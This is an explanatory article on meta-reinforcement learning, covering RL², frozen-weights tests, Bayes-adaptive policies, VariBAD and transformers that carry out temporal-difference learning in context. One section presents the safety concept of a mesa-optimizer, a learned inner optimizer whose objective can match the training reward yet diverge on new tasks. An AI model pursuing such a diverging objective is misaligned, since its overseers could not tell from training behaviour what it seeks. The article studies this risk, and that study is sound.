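# Learned reinforcement learning algorithms: what training on many tasks produces inside an agent

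## What it means for training to produce a learning procedure

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and a training program adjusts the agent so that high rewards become more likely. This usually produces an agent that is good at one task. *Meta-reinforcement learning* instead trains an agent on a collection of tasks, so that it becomes good at learning new tasks from that collection.

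After training on many tasks, an agent that is a neural network with some form of memory can improve at an unfamiliar task over a few attempts, even when all its weights are fixed. Neural networks normally learn through changes to their weights. Since the weights are fixed here, the improvement has to come from the network's short-lived internal activity or from the record of recent events that it takes as input. Researchers agree that this happens, but they agree much less about what training has put into the network and how far the variety of the training tasks is responsible for it.

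### Tasks, policies and hidden information

The standard description of a task is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. As Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, define it, an MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a horizon $T$, the number of steps before the run ends. One such run is an *episode*. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The *return* of an episode is its discounted sum of rewards,

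$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) illustrates the definition with a racing game. The state is the view of the track and details such as the car's speed, and the actions are steering, accelerating and braking. Crossing the finish line earns a reward of 1, and because $\gamma$ is below 1, finishing early is worth more than finishing late. If the slipperiness of the track varies from race to race, each degree of slipperiness gives a different MDP, although the controls and the goal remain the same. A set of MDPs like this, with a probability for each, is a *task distribution*.

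If the driver knew how slippery the track was, each race would be an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Researchers call that easier setting multi-task reinforcement learning. In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent isn't told which task it is in and can only infer it from the results of its actions, which makes the problem one of *partial observability*. The policy therefore needs the agent's history, or a good summary of it, as well as the current state.

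Two kinds of network can provide this. A *recurrent network* reads its input one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step, the same weights combine the new input with the old hidden state to produce an action and an updated hidden state. A *transformer* reads a long stretch of the past directly, as entries in a context window. An operation called attention weighs the earlier entries by their relevance to the current one. Entries that drop out of the window are lost.

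The simplest task that calls for learning is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine. Each of its $k$ arms pays 1 with some probability, $p_i$ for arm $i$, and otherwise 0. The agent tries to collect as much as it can in a fixed number of pulls. There is no state to track, so the only difficulty is not knowing the $p_i$. If the agent settles on an arm too soon, it may be stuck with a poor one, but if it keeps sampling, it wastes pulls on arms it already has reason to avoid. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) turned this into a task distribution in *RL²* by drawing a new value of each $p_i$ for each task from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

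### One trial from start to finish

Duan and colleagues call a series of episodes in one fixed task a *trial*.

The training program draws a task from the distribution and sets the network's memory to its blank starting state. At each step the network receives the current observation, its last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks whether an episode has just ended. At the first step there is no last action or reward, so Duan and colleagues fill those places with zeros. The network updates its memory and produces probabilities for its next action. The program samples an action from these, the environment responds, and the loop continues.

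In ordinary reinforcement learning, only the training program needs the reward. Here the agent also receives it as an input, because the reward function is part of what the agent has to discover. Without that input, an agent playing a bandit would know which arm it had pulled but not whether the arm had produced a reward.

When an episode ends, the environment returns to a starting state, but the agent keeps its memory. Duan and colleagues built a maze task in which the agent gets two episodes in the same maze, with the target in the same place. The best plan is to explore efficiently in the first episode and walk straight to the target in the second, which is possible only if the agent remembers the target's location. The program wipes the memory and draws another task only after both episodes, which together make up a trial.

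Then comes the slow part. After a batch of trials, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to raise the expected return of the whole trial. With $p(M)$ for the task distribution and $n$ episodes of $T$ steps to a trial, the quantity it tries to raise is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)} \left[ \, \mathbb{E} \left[ \sum_{t=0}^{nT} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; M, \theta \right] \right].$$

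Because the sum runs across episode boundaries, an early pull that yields no reward can still raise $J$ if the information improves later pulls. Beck and colleagues describe a variant in which the first few episodes of a trial do not count towards the objective, which favours bolder exploration.

So there are two processes of adaptation, one inside the other. The *outer loop* changes the weights slowly, over many thousands of trials. The *inner loop* adapts within a single trial, through activations or context, while the weights stay fixed. For such a network, a programmer writes the outer loop's algorithm and chooses the architecture, task distribution and objective, but training produces the inner loop.

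Some meta-reinforcement learning methods use a learning procedure designed by people. In Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a well-known alternative that Beck and colleagues compare with RL², the inner loop is a hand-written gradient step on the weights, and the outer loop only finds a good starting point for it. The learning algorithm is therefore known in advance, whereas researchers have to work out what algorithm a memory-based agent has learned.

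### The frozen-weights test

How can one tell that the inner loop exists? During training both processes run together, and a rising score could come from either. The remedy is to switch the outer loop off. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained a recurrent network on two-armed bandits for 20,000 trials of 100 pulls each. They then set the learning rate, the size of the weight changes, to zero and ran the network on 300 newly drawn bandits, with its memory reset at the start of each. (Readers who go to the original should know that it uses "episode" for what is here a trial, and "trial" for a single pull.)

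Their measure was *cumulative regret*. If the best arm pays $\mu^*$ on average and the arm chosen at pull $t$ pays $\mu_{a_t}$, the regret after $T$ pulls is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \mu^* - \mu_{a_t} \right).$$

An agent that chooses at random accumulates regret at a constant rate, while one that is learning accumulates it more and more slowly, so its cumulative regret curve flattens. If the curve flattens with the learning rate set to zero, changes to the weights cannot explain the improvement.

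Wang and colleagues also ran a control in which they removed only the reward from the network's inputs, and performance fell to chance. They had expected this result, which was nearly inevitable in a bandit whose arms are interchangeable. But the control does show that the improvement depended on feedback received within the trial, because a fixed habit acquired in training would have persisted without the reward signal.

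The 300 test bandits were new only in their exact combinations of payout probabilities, which the network had almost certainly never encountered. They came from the same distribution as the training bandits, so passing the test shows that the agent can learn tasks of a familiar kind. Beck and colleagues regard performance outside the training distribution as the weak point of this family of methods. Training a network end to end on a narrow set of tasks doesn't ensure that it can learn others, whereas a hand-written gradient step can in principle keep improving a policy on an unfamiliar task.

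Wang and colleagues trace the idea to work on "fixed-weight" learning in recurrent networks from 1990 onwards. *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent* (Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, 2001) gave it the form that later researchers adopted, and the same three researchers developed it in a companion paper, *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*. They trained a recurrent network on a series of functions and, at each step, supplied the correct answer to the previous step as an extra input. After training on enough functions from the same family, the network could learn a new one without changing its weights. This was supervised learning, with each correct answer arriving one step late. In November 2016 Duan and colleagues, at Berkeley and OpenAI, and Wang and colleagues, at DeepMind, separately replaced the correct answer with a reward. A reward indicates only how good the chosen action was,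 not how good the alternatives would have been, so the network has to learn what to try as well as what to conclude from the results. Later work extended the approach to transformers, where it is called *in-context reinforcement learning*, meaning that the agent improves at a new task by using the actions and rewards in its context, with no change to its weights.

### Inner optimizers, and three claims to keep apart

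In one sense, a network that passes the frozen-weights test contains a reinforcement learning algorithm almost by definition. Beck and colleagues define a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function that takes the data collected so far and returns a policy. Any network whose behaviour depends on its history fits that description, even if it performs badly. The interesting questions are which function it is and how the network computes it.

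A much stronger description comes from research on AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an *optimizer* if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside it. By this standard a training algorithm is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in but is not an optimizer, because the search that produced it took place in its designer's mind. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word for "below"), or more plainly an *inner optimizer*. The term refers to the whole network, which runs a search algorithm, and not to a smaller agent inside it.

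The objective of that search comes from training rather than from a programmer. It may match the reward on every training task and differ from it on other tasks. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors are red. Training could produce a search for doors or a search for red things, and no one could tell which from the training mazes. This possibility is why the question matters for safety. Hubinger and colleagues named RL² and the work of Wang and colleagues as the existing research that seemed closest to producing inner optimizers.

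Between a bending regret curve and an inner optimizer lies a long distance, and three claims mark it out:

- (a) The agent's behaviour improves within a new task while its weights are frozen.
- (b) The improvement follows an identifiable procedure, such as Bayesian inference or a known reinforcement learning algorithm.
- (c) That procedure searches for whatever scores well on an objective of its own.

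A two-armed bandit shows how much they can differ. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and a coin flip before each trial decides which is which. Wang and colleagues used this as their "easy" version. Suppose training produces a network that follows a simple rule: repeat the last pull if it was rewarded, and otherwise switch arms. The first pull is a guess, with an average reward of 0.5. From the second pull on, the network chooses the better arm 90 percent of the time, and its average reward is 0.82. It has improved with frozen weights, so claim (a) holds. But the rule needs only the last action and the last reward, which are both inputs, so a network with no memory could follow it.

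Suppose instead that the network keeps a tally. A payout from one arm and a blank from the other are equally good evidence that the first arm is better, and each such result multiplies the odds in its favour by nine. A network that always pulls the arm with more evidence in its favour is doing exact Bayesian inference about which of the two tasks it faces. By the fourth pull it chooses the better arm about 97 percent of the time, and it keeps improving after the crude rule has stopped improving. The two procedures also differ in individual choices. After three payouts and then a blank from the same arm, a network following the crude rule switches arms, while one keeping a tally stays. Careful records of behaviour can therefore support claim (b) by showing which procedure fits the choices.

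Such evidence was scarce for a long time. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a hypothesis that these networks carry out a reinforcement learning algorithm as they process their context. For the early recurrent agents, it also reports a rival hypothesis that the network works out which training tasks the present one resembles and acts as if it were in one of those. In the small bandit example, the two hypotheses amount to the same thing, because there are only two tasks and the network only has to learn to tell them apart. In richer settings, they differ on tasks unlike any in training, where a general algorithm could still make progress but a network that relies on recognizing training tasks would have no suitable match.

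Claim (c) is harder still. A third network might keep the same tally, use it to compute each arm's expected payout, and pull the arm with the higher one. This has the form of a small search over options against a represented objective. But the network makes the same choices as the plain tally on every bandit in the distribution, so no record of pulls from those bandits, however long, can distinguish the two. Telling them apart would require examining their internal computation or testing them on tasks where they would behave differently, such as bandits whose arms pay prizes of different sizes. Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and not on its input-output behaviour. They also acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, so even researchers who could read a network's full computation might still disagree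 about what to call it.

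## Theory: the best policy over many tasks is one that learns

The outer loop trains the agent to increase its average return over a task distribution, without rewarding learning separately. For many task distributions, the policy with the highest average return learns within the trial, so training that gets close to the optimum has to produce an inner loop. This argument comes from Bayesian decision theory and is decades older than RL².

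A two-armed bandit illustrates this. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55 in every task, so an agent can learn its value during training. The second gives a reward of 1 with probability $p$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each task. When is the second arm worth trying?

### An unknown task is a hidden state

The outer objective $J$ averages over tasks, so it is also the expected return of one larger game in which the task $M$ is drawn at random at the start and hidden from the agent. *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* (2023) formalizes this game as a partially observable process whose full state is the pair $(s, M)$. The agent observes only $s$, and the horizon covers all the episodes of the trial.

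A policy that depends only on $s$ must behave the same way in every task where $s$ occurs. In the bandit, the only observations are the results of past pulls, so a policy without memory is a plan fixed in advance. With two pulls, the best such plan takes the known arm twice and earns 1.10 on average. To earn more, a policy must base its second choice on the first result.

### Beliefs as states

The history grows with every step, but the agent doesn't need all of it. Let the belief state $b_t(M)$ be the probability that the task is $M$, given everything seen up to step $t$. It starts as the task distribution itself, $b_0(M) = p(M)$. When action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ leads to reward $r_t$ and next state $s_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

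$$b_{t+1}(M) = \frac{P_M(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, b_t(M)}{\sum_{M'} P_{M'}(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, b_t(M')} .$$

Here $P_M$ is the probability of that outcome in task $M$. Tasks in which the outcome was likely gain weight relative to the others. The agent's probability of choosing $a_t$ doesn't appear, because the agent chose without knowing $M$, so its choice is no evidence about $M$. For the unknown arm, $k$ payouts in $n$ pulls give an expected payout of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ on the next pull. That is 0.5 before any pull, 0.667 after one pull that pays out and 0.333 after one that doesn't.

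Now treat the pair $(s, b)$ as the state. From the agent's position, the probability of each outcome is an average over tasks, weighted by the belief:

$$P(r, s' \mid s, b, a) = \sum_M b(M)\, P_M(r, s' \mid s, a).$$

The outcome then fixes the next belief $b'$ through Bayes' rule. Both steps depend only on $s$, $b$ and $a$, so the pairs form an ordinary Markov decision process, and its transition probabilities follow from the task distribution. The hidden task has dropped out, and what began as a learning problem is now a planning problem. Researchers call the result a *Bayes-adaptive* Markov decision process. With $n$ steps left, the highest expected return satisfies the Bellman equation, which builds the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it:

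$$V_n(s, b) = \max_a \sum_{r, s'} P(r, s' \mid s, b, a) \left[\, r + \gamma\, V_{n-1}(s', b') \,\right], \qquad V_0 = 0 .$$

The policy that takes the maximizing action each time is the *Bayes-adaptive policy*, and no other policy has a higher $J$. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, call the pair of state and belief an exact sufficient statistic, because an optimal policy needs nothing else from the history. When the trial has a fixed length, the policy also needs the number of steps left. The equation has no term that rewards exploration. Information raises the value only through $b'$, and only if it could change a later choice.

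### Two pulls of an unknown arm

With one pull left, the known arm is better, at 0.55 against 0.50.

With two pulls left, suppose the agent tries the unknown arm first. It expects 0.50 from that pull. Half the time the arm pays, its expected payout rises to 0.667, and the agent stays with it. The other half of the time the expected payout falls to 0.333, and the agent goes back to the known arm. The total is

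$$0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.667 + 0.5 \times 0.55 = 1.108,$$

against 1.10 for playing safe. The first pull gives up 0.05, and what it reveals is worth 0.058 on the second. With three pulls the same calculation gives 1.725 against 1.65, so the advantage of exploring has grown ninefold. The belief at the start is identical in all these cases, and only the time left to use the information has changed.

Working backwards like this soon becomes impossible because the number of state-belief pairs grows exponentially with the planning horizon, as Duff (2002) points out in *Optimal learning*, a dissertation on computing such policies. Bandits are an exception because their optimal strategy follows from *Gittins indices*, which take relatively little computation, as Duff and Barto note in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*. Each arm gets an index that depends only on its own record,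 and the agent pulls the arm with the highest index. For most other problems the exact policy is impractical to compute, which is why it is interesting that training might approximate it.

### How training can reach Bayesian answers without computing them

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why a network trained with RL² may behave as if it had a belief state and a Bellman equation over beliefs, even though the training program contains neither.

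Ortega and colleagues begin with pure prediction. The program drew $p$ uniformly, but high values of $p$ are overrepresented among the training trials in which the unknown arm paid on its first pull. In two thirds of these trials, the arm pays again on the next pull. A network that fits the frequencies in its training data will therefore predict 0.667, which is the Bayesian answer. They describe the data as already filtered by Bayes' rule, because sampling the tasks produces outcomes in the proportions that the rule gives.

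In general, let $\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that a predictor assigns to a whole sequence of observations $\tau$, and let its loss be $-\log \pi(\tau)$. The average loss over tasks is

$$-\sum_{\tau} P(\tau) \log \pi(\tau), \qquad P(\tau) = \sum_M p(M)\, P(\tau \mid M),$$

and its minimum lies exactly at $\pi = P$. Conditioned on the past, that mixture gives

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_M P(M \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid M, x_{<t}),$$

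the prediction of each task weighted by its current probability. So the best predictor updates on evidence although its weights are fixed. This is *amortized inference*. Training pays the cost of inference in advance, over many sampled tasks, and the finished network maps a history to an answer in one pass.

The network's memory must then contain a sufficient statistic. For a coin of unknown bias, the counts of heads and tails are enough. Twenty tosses have about a million possible sequences but only 21 possible tallies, and every sequence with the same tally calls for the same prediction. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on such coins, in runs of ten tosses, and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed a lattice much like the one the counts would form, and heads-then-tails led to nearly the same state as tails-then-heads.

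Choosing actions is harder than predicting, because the data depend on the policy and the optimal policy isn't available to generate them. Training has to improve the policy while fitting the consequences of its actions. In Ortega and colleagues' method, the network estimates the future reward of each action from the history. The program starts with nearly random choices and slowly shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates. If this process reaches its optimum, it produces the Bayes-adaptive policy for the training distribution.

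### VariBAD: a network with an explicit belief

A recurrent network trained as in RL² has to find its own way of storing a belief among its activations. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, built one into the design. They represent each task by a short vector $m$, whose meaning training determines, and they divide the agent into three networks:

- The *encoder* is a recurrent network that reads the history $\tau_{:t}$ and outputs a probability distribution $q(m \mid \tau_{:t})$, in the form of a mean and a variance for each number in $m$. This distribution stands in for the belief state.
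- The *decoder* takes a value of $m$ and predicts the states and rewards of the entire trial, including those still to come.
- The *policy* receives the current state together with the means and variances, so its actions can depend on how uncertain the belief is.

At each step $t$, training raises the quantity

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\left[ \log p(\tau_{:H^+} \mid m) \right] - \mathrm{KL}\left( q(m \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, q(m \mid \tau_{:t-1}) \right),$$

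where $H^+$ is the length of the trial. The first term is high when the decoder can predict the whole trial from the belief. The second measures how far the belief has moved since the previous step, and it keeps the belief from moving further than the new evidence warrants. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy alongside. At test time the decoder goes unused and all weights stay fixed. Without the decoder and its objective, as Zintgraf and colleagues point out, the design would reduce to RL².

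VariBAD was tested on a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal. The agent starts in a corner, loses 0.1 for every step spent off the goal and gains 1 for every step on it, and has four episodes of 15 steps each. The trained agent searched the cells systematically. The decoder's predicted chance of reward fell towards zero at each cell the agent had visited, and the variance of the belief dropped sharply once the agent found the goal. From the third episode on, VariBAD did as well as a policy that knows where the goal is, one episode later than a hand-computed Bayes-adaptive policy.

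Of the methods tested on simulated robots that had to discover things such as which direction to run in, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. RL² received less reward on one of these problems, and its training was slower and less stable. An explicit belief appears to make the policy easier to train, but RL² shows that a network can adapt quickly without one.

### Posterior sampling

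*Posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, is a way to act on a belief that takes less computation than solving the Bellman equation over beliefs. It draws one task at random from the belief state, follows the policy that would be optimal if that task were the true one, updates the belief on the results, and draws again. It takes less computation because it only plans for a known task. However, it never chooses an action for the information it will bring.

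In the grid, posterior sampling picks a possible goal cell, walks straight to it, and then picks another, often crossing ground it has already covered. It needed six episodes to match the informed policy. In the bandit, it draws a value of $p$ and pulls the unknown arm if the value exceeds 0.55. At the start that happens 45 percent of the time, whether two pulls remain or two thousand. For short trials the exact expected totals are easy to work out:

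| Policy | Two pulls | Three pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Known arm every time | 1.100 | 1.650 |
| Posterior sampling, with a new draw before each pull | 1.074 | 1.634 |
| Bayes-adaptive policy | 1.108 | 1.725 |
| Policy that knows $p$ in advance | 1.303 | 1.954 |

In trials this short, posterior sampling earns less reward than a policy that never explores. It often explores on the last pull, when the information can no longer help.

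The training signal determines which of the two policies a network acquires. Ortega and colleagues show that a network learns posterior sampling when it is trained to imitate an expert who knows each task. An expert who knows $p$ pulls the unknown arm in the 45 percent of tasks where $p$ is above 0.55. A network that fits the expert's first action without knowing $p$ will therefore choose that arm with probability 0.45, just as posterior sampling does. The expert never explores, so its actions give the network no examples of exploring for later benefit. To learn that behavior, the network has to be trained on the return of the whole trial.

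### When variety creates no pressure to learn

Learning is worthwhile only if the best action depends on something the agent doesn't know at the start and can find out in time to use. A wide range of tasks alone doesn't guarantee this.

Training on varied tasks does not always favor a policy that learns within a trial. If each machine displayed its value of $p$ on the front, the tasks would be as varied as before, but the agent would know $p$ from its first observation. The optimal policy would read the number and act on it, behaving differently on different machines with nothing to learn within a trial. If $p$ instead ranged only from 0 to 0.5, there would still be infinitely many tasks, but all would have the same best action, and the optimal policy would always pull the known arm. Learning also doesn't help in the single-pull version of the bandit, because the trial ends before the agent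 can use any information it gains.

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out where the boundary lies in a related bandit. One arm always pays 0. The other pays a noisy amount whose average $\mu$ varies between tasks around $-1$, with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, while individual payouts vary around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. An agent with $T$ pulls spends $n$ of them on the noisy arm, forms an estimate $\hat\mu$, and keeps the arm only if the estimate is positive. The best amount of exploration is

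$$n^{*} = \arg\max_{n} \left[ -n + \mathbb{E}\left[ (T - n)\, \mu \, \mathbf{1}\{\hat{\mu} > 0\} \right] \right],$$

where $-n$ is the average cost of the exploratory pulls, and the other term is what the agent earns afterwards if it keeps the arm.

Suppose a single pull reveals $\mu$ exactly. If $\sigma_p$ is 0.5, the noisy arm is better in only about 2 percent of tasks, and knowing $\mu$ adds about 0.004 to the expected reward of each remaining pull. The exploratory pull loses 1 on average, so making up the loss takes more than 230 further pulls. If $\sigma_p$ is 5, knowing $\mu$ adds about 1.5 per pull, and the next pull is enough to make up the loss. More noise makes exploring less worthwhile because each pull reveals less about $\mu$. Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp boundary between conditions where exploring the noisy arm is optimal and conditions where the best policy never pulls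 it. The exploring region grew as $T$ increased.

They then trained recurrent networks across a grid of values for $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$. The networks showed the same two regimes, and the boundary between them was close to the calculated one. In a maze task, they kept the variety of tasks fixed and changed only the trial length. After training on short trials, agents walked straight to a small reward that was always in the same place. After training on longer trials, they searched for larger rewards whose positions changed from task to task. The time an agent has in each task can therefore determine whether training on varied tasks produces an agent that learns.

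Training can also favor a policy that learns when nobody designed a variety of tasks. Ortega and colleagues consider an agent with limited memory that trains continuously on one long stream of data. The agent repeatedly returns to a memory state it has been in before. Each stretch between returns works like a trial in which the unknown task is the hidden condition of the data source at that time. Training on a single source could therefore produce an unintended inner loop, and they describe the lack of control over what it learns as an open problem in AI safety. They argue that this is possible but give no experiment showing how often it happens.

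### What the theory leaves open

All of this describes the optimum, which training may not reach. Ortega and colleagues themselves call it "a very strong assumption" that it does. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a revised version of the survey by Beck and colleagues, explains that it is hard for an agent to learn to gather information before it can use it, or to learn to use information it never gathers. The same problem arises in the two-pull bandit. Until the network's second choice responds to the first result, trying the unknown arm only loses 0.05, so training will push the network away from it.

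Lange and Sprekeler may have seen the same trap at larger scale. They trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, under conditions just inside the region where exploring is optimal. Some learned to explore, while others never pulled the noisy arm. Away from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved similarly. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) later compared trained networks directly with exact Bayesian solutions.

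The theory also does not determine how a network computes its choices. A table indexed by counts could produce the optimal actions, and so could an explicit search through possible futures. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes an algorithm that searches by growing a tree of possible actions and outcomes before each move, and its choices provably converge to the Bayes-adaptive ones. The network's memory has to hold enough information for the optimal actions, but it may hold more, and Ortega and colleagues note that training runs from different starting points can organize the memory differently. So even optimal behaviour would not show whether claim (c), the one about search, is true, and this gap matters in the dispute over inner optimizers.

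The Bayes-adaptive policy is optimal only for the task distribution that supplied its starting belief. Suppose the unknown arm paid at a rate of either 0.1 or 0.6 in every training task, and the agent now meets one that pays at 0.4. The results fit 0.6 better than 0.1, so with more pulls the agent becomes increasingly certain that the rate is 0.6, and it keeps pulling this arm even though the known arm pays 0.55. The agent's inference is correct given the training distribution, but more data can't fix the error because a task that starts with zero probability can never gain any.

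A real network's behavior is harder to predict because it only approximates this inference, and it learned to do so on the kinds of history it met in training. Zintgraf and colleagues expect two failures on unfamiliar tasks: the encoder will form a wrong belief, and the policy will not act well on beliefs unlike those in training. But the approximation could also do better than exact inference. A network trained on rates of 0.1 and 0.6 might have learned something closer to a running average of payouts, which would work better at a rate of 0.4.

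## Theory: which reinforcement learning algorithms a transformer can carry out

Unlike Bayesian theory, which starts from the best choices, other theoretical work starts from the computation and asks whether some setting of a transformer's weights makes it run a textbook reinforcement learning algorithm on the contents of its context. If training reliably led to such a setting, claim (b) would hold for that network, and a researcher could confirm it by reading the weights.

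Most of the results concern *policy evaluation*, the problem of estimating the *value* of each state under a fixed policy. A state's value is the expected discounted return from that state onwards. Policy evaluation is only part of reinforcement learning because it doesn't include choosing actions, though many methods for improving a policy rely on its estimates.

### Temporal-difference learning

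The *Monte Carlo* method estimates a state's value by starting there many times, letting each run finish and averaging the returns. *Temporal-difference learning*, or TD, instead updates the estimate after every step, using the current estimate for the next state.

Describe each state $s$ by a vector of features $\phi(s)$, and estimate its value as $w^\top \phi(s)$, where $w$ is a vector that the algorithm adjusts. After a transition from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ with reward $r_t$, the *TD error* is

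$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\, w^\top \phi(s_{t+1}) - w^\top \phi(s_t),$$

and the update, with step size $\alpha$, is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\, \delta_t\, \phi(s_t).$$

The first two terms of $\delta_t$ give a newer estimate of the value of $s_t$, which is made one step later and includes one real reward. If this estimate is higher than the old one, the update raises the old one. A batch version averages the updates over $n$ recorded transitions and can reuse the same transitions many times.

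Suppose state A always leads to state B with no reward, and B leads to the end of the episode with a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true values are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. Each state has its own feature, both estimates start at zero, and each update corrects the full error. Information about the reward then moves back one step per pass. On the first pass, the error is 1 at B and 0 at A, so only B's estimate changes. On the second pass, A's error is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and correcting it makes both estimates right.

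### One layer of attention as one update

A transformer holds its context as columns of numbers. In each attention layer, every column receives a weighted sum of information from the other columns, with weights that depend on a score for each pair. Standard attention passes the scores through *softmax*, which makes them positive and add up to 1. *Linear attention* uses the raw scores, which can be negative. It is easier to analyse, and most of the proofs depend on it.

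Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, constructed weights with which each layer of linear attention performs exactly one batch TD update. The input has one column for each transition and a last column for the state $q$ whose value the network should estimate:

$$Z_0 = \begin{bmatrix} \phi_0 & \cdots & \phi_{n-1} & \phi_q \\ \gamma \phi_1 & \cdots & \gamma \phi_n & 0 \\ r_0 & \cdots & r_{n-1} & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

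Only the bottom row changes from layer to layer. Write $y_j$ for the bottom entry of column $j$ and $y_q$ for that of the last column. At the start $y_j$ is just the reward $r_j$, which is also the TD error when $w$ is zero. With the constructed weights, every layer then makes two changes at once:

$$y_q \leftarrow y_q - \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_j y_j\, \phi_j^\top \phi_q, \qquad y_i \leftarrow y_i - \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_j y_j\, \phi_j^\top (\phi_i - \gamma \phi_{i+1}).$$

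The first change adds every transition's TD error to the last column, weighted by how similar the transition's starting state is to $q$. A batch TD update would change the estimate for $q$ by the same amount with the opposite sign, so the network's output is $-y_q$. The second change updates each TD error to reflect the new estimates, so that the next layer can use it. The vector $w$ itself never appears in the network.

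In the two-state chain, with A as the query and $\alpha/n = 1$, the bottom row starts as $(0, 1, 0)$. It becomes $(0.9, 0, 0)$ after one layer and $(0, 0, -0.9)$ after two, so the output is 0.9, the correct value. A one-layer network would output 0. Depth therefore limits how many updates the network can make in a single pass.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues tested a 15-layer network with these weights on 300 random tasks, and its error fell as the context grew longer. They also constructed weights for three related evaluation methods, including *residual gradient*, a variant of TD that also accounts for how changing $w$ alters the estimate for the next state.

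### Algorithms that explore and plan

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, showed how to construct transformers that carry out algorithms for choosing actions. One is LinUCB, a bandit algorithm for arms whose average payout is an unknown linear function of their features. LinUCB fits a regression to past payouts, adds a bonus to each arm's predicted payout that is larger when the prediction is less certain, and favours the arm with the highest total. The transformer carries out the regression by gradient descent, spread over its layers. The paper also gives a construction for Thompson sampling on these bandits. In both cases the number of layers grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ for a trial of $T$ steps.

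Their third algorithm, UCB-VI, is for small Markov decision processes. It estimates the transition probabilities from experience, adds bonuses for actions it has rarely tried, and plans backwards from the end of the episode. A transformer with $2H+8$ layers can be built to do this for episodes of $H$ steps, but its width must also grow with the number of states, actions and episodes. UCB-VI comes closer to claim (c) than TD does, because it compares actions by the values it computes through planning.

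Lin and colleagues also analysed a way of training that could produce these algorithms. In *supervised pretraining*, the data are histories of some algorithm acting in many tasks, and an expert labels each step with an action for the network to predict. If the expert is itself a learning algorithm, the network comes to imitate that algorithm. If the expert knows the task and always gives the optimal action, the network comes to imitate posterior sampling, as Ortega and colleagues also found. For rewards between $-1$ and 1, the difference in total reward between the network and its target is, with high probability, at most

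$$c\, T^2 \sqrt{\mathcal{R}} \left( \sqrt{\frac{\log (\mathcal{N}\, T/p)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon} \right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of histories, $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many different behaviours the network could express, $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best available network is from the target, $p$ is the probability that the bound fails, and $c$ is a constant. The factor $\mathcal{R}$ is 1 if the target algorithm also collected the data, and grows as the algorithm that collected the data differs more from the target.

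The bound is loose. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for LinUCB $n$ must grow at least as fast as $T^{6.5}$ for the bound on imitation error to be as small as LinUCB's own regret. For trials of 100 pulls, that is $10^{13}$ histories, each from a freshly drawn task. Networks may need far fewer, but the theorem gives no guarantee for datasets of realistic size. It also assumes that training has found the weights that fit the data best. Wang, Blaser and colleagues object that the constructions are overly complicated and that nobody has shown that any form of training produces them.

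### From possible weights to trained ones

There is evidence that training produces the constructed weights for TD. Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained a three-layer linear transformer on random versions of Boyan's chain, a small standard problem for testing evaluation algorithms. The outer loop was a form of TD applied to the transformer's weights, and it only pushed the network towards accurate value estimates. Training could change every entry of the weight matrices. After 4,000 tasks, the weights, averaged over 30 runs, closely matched the construction up to scale. The network could have carried out residual gradient instead, but training consistently led to TD.

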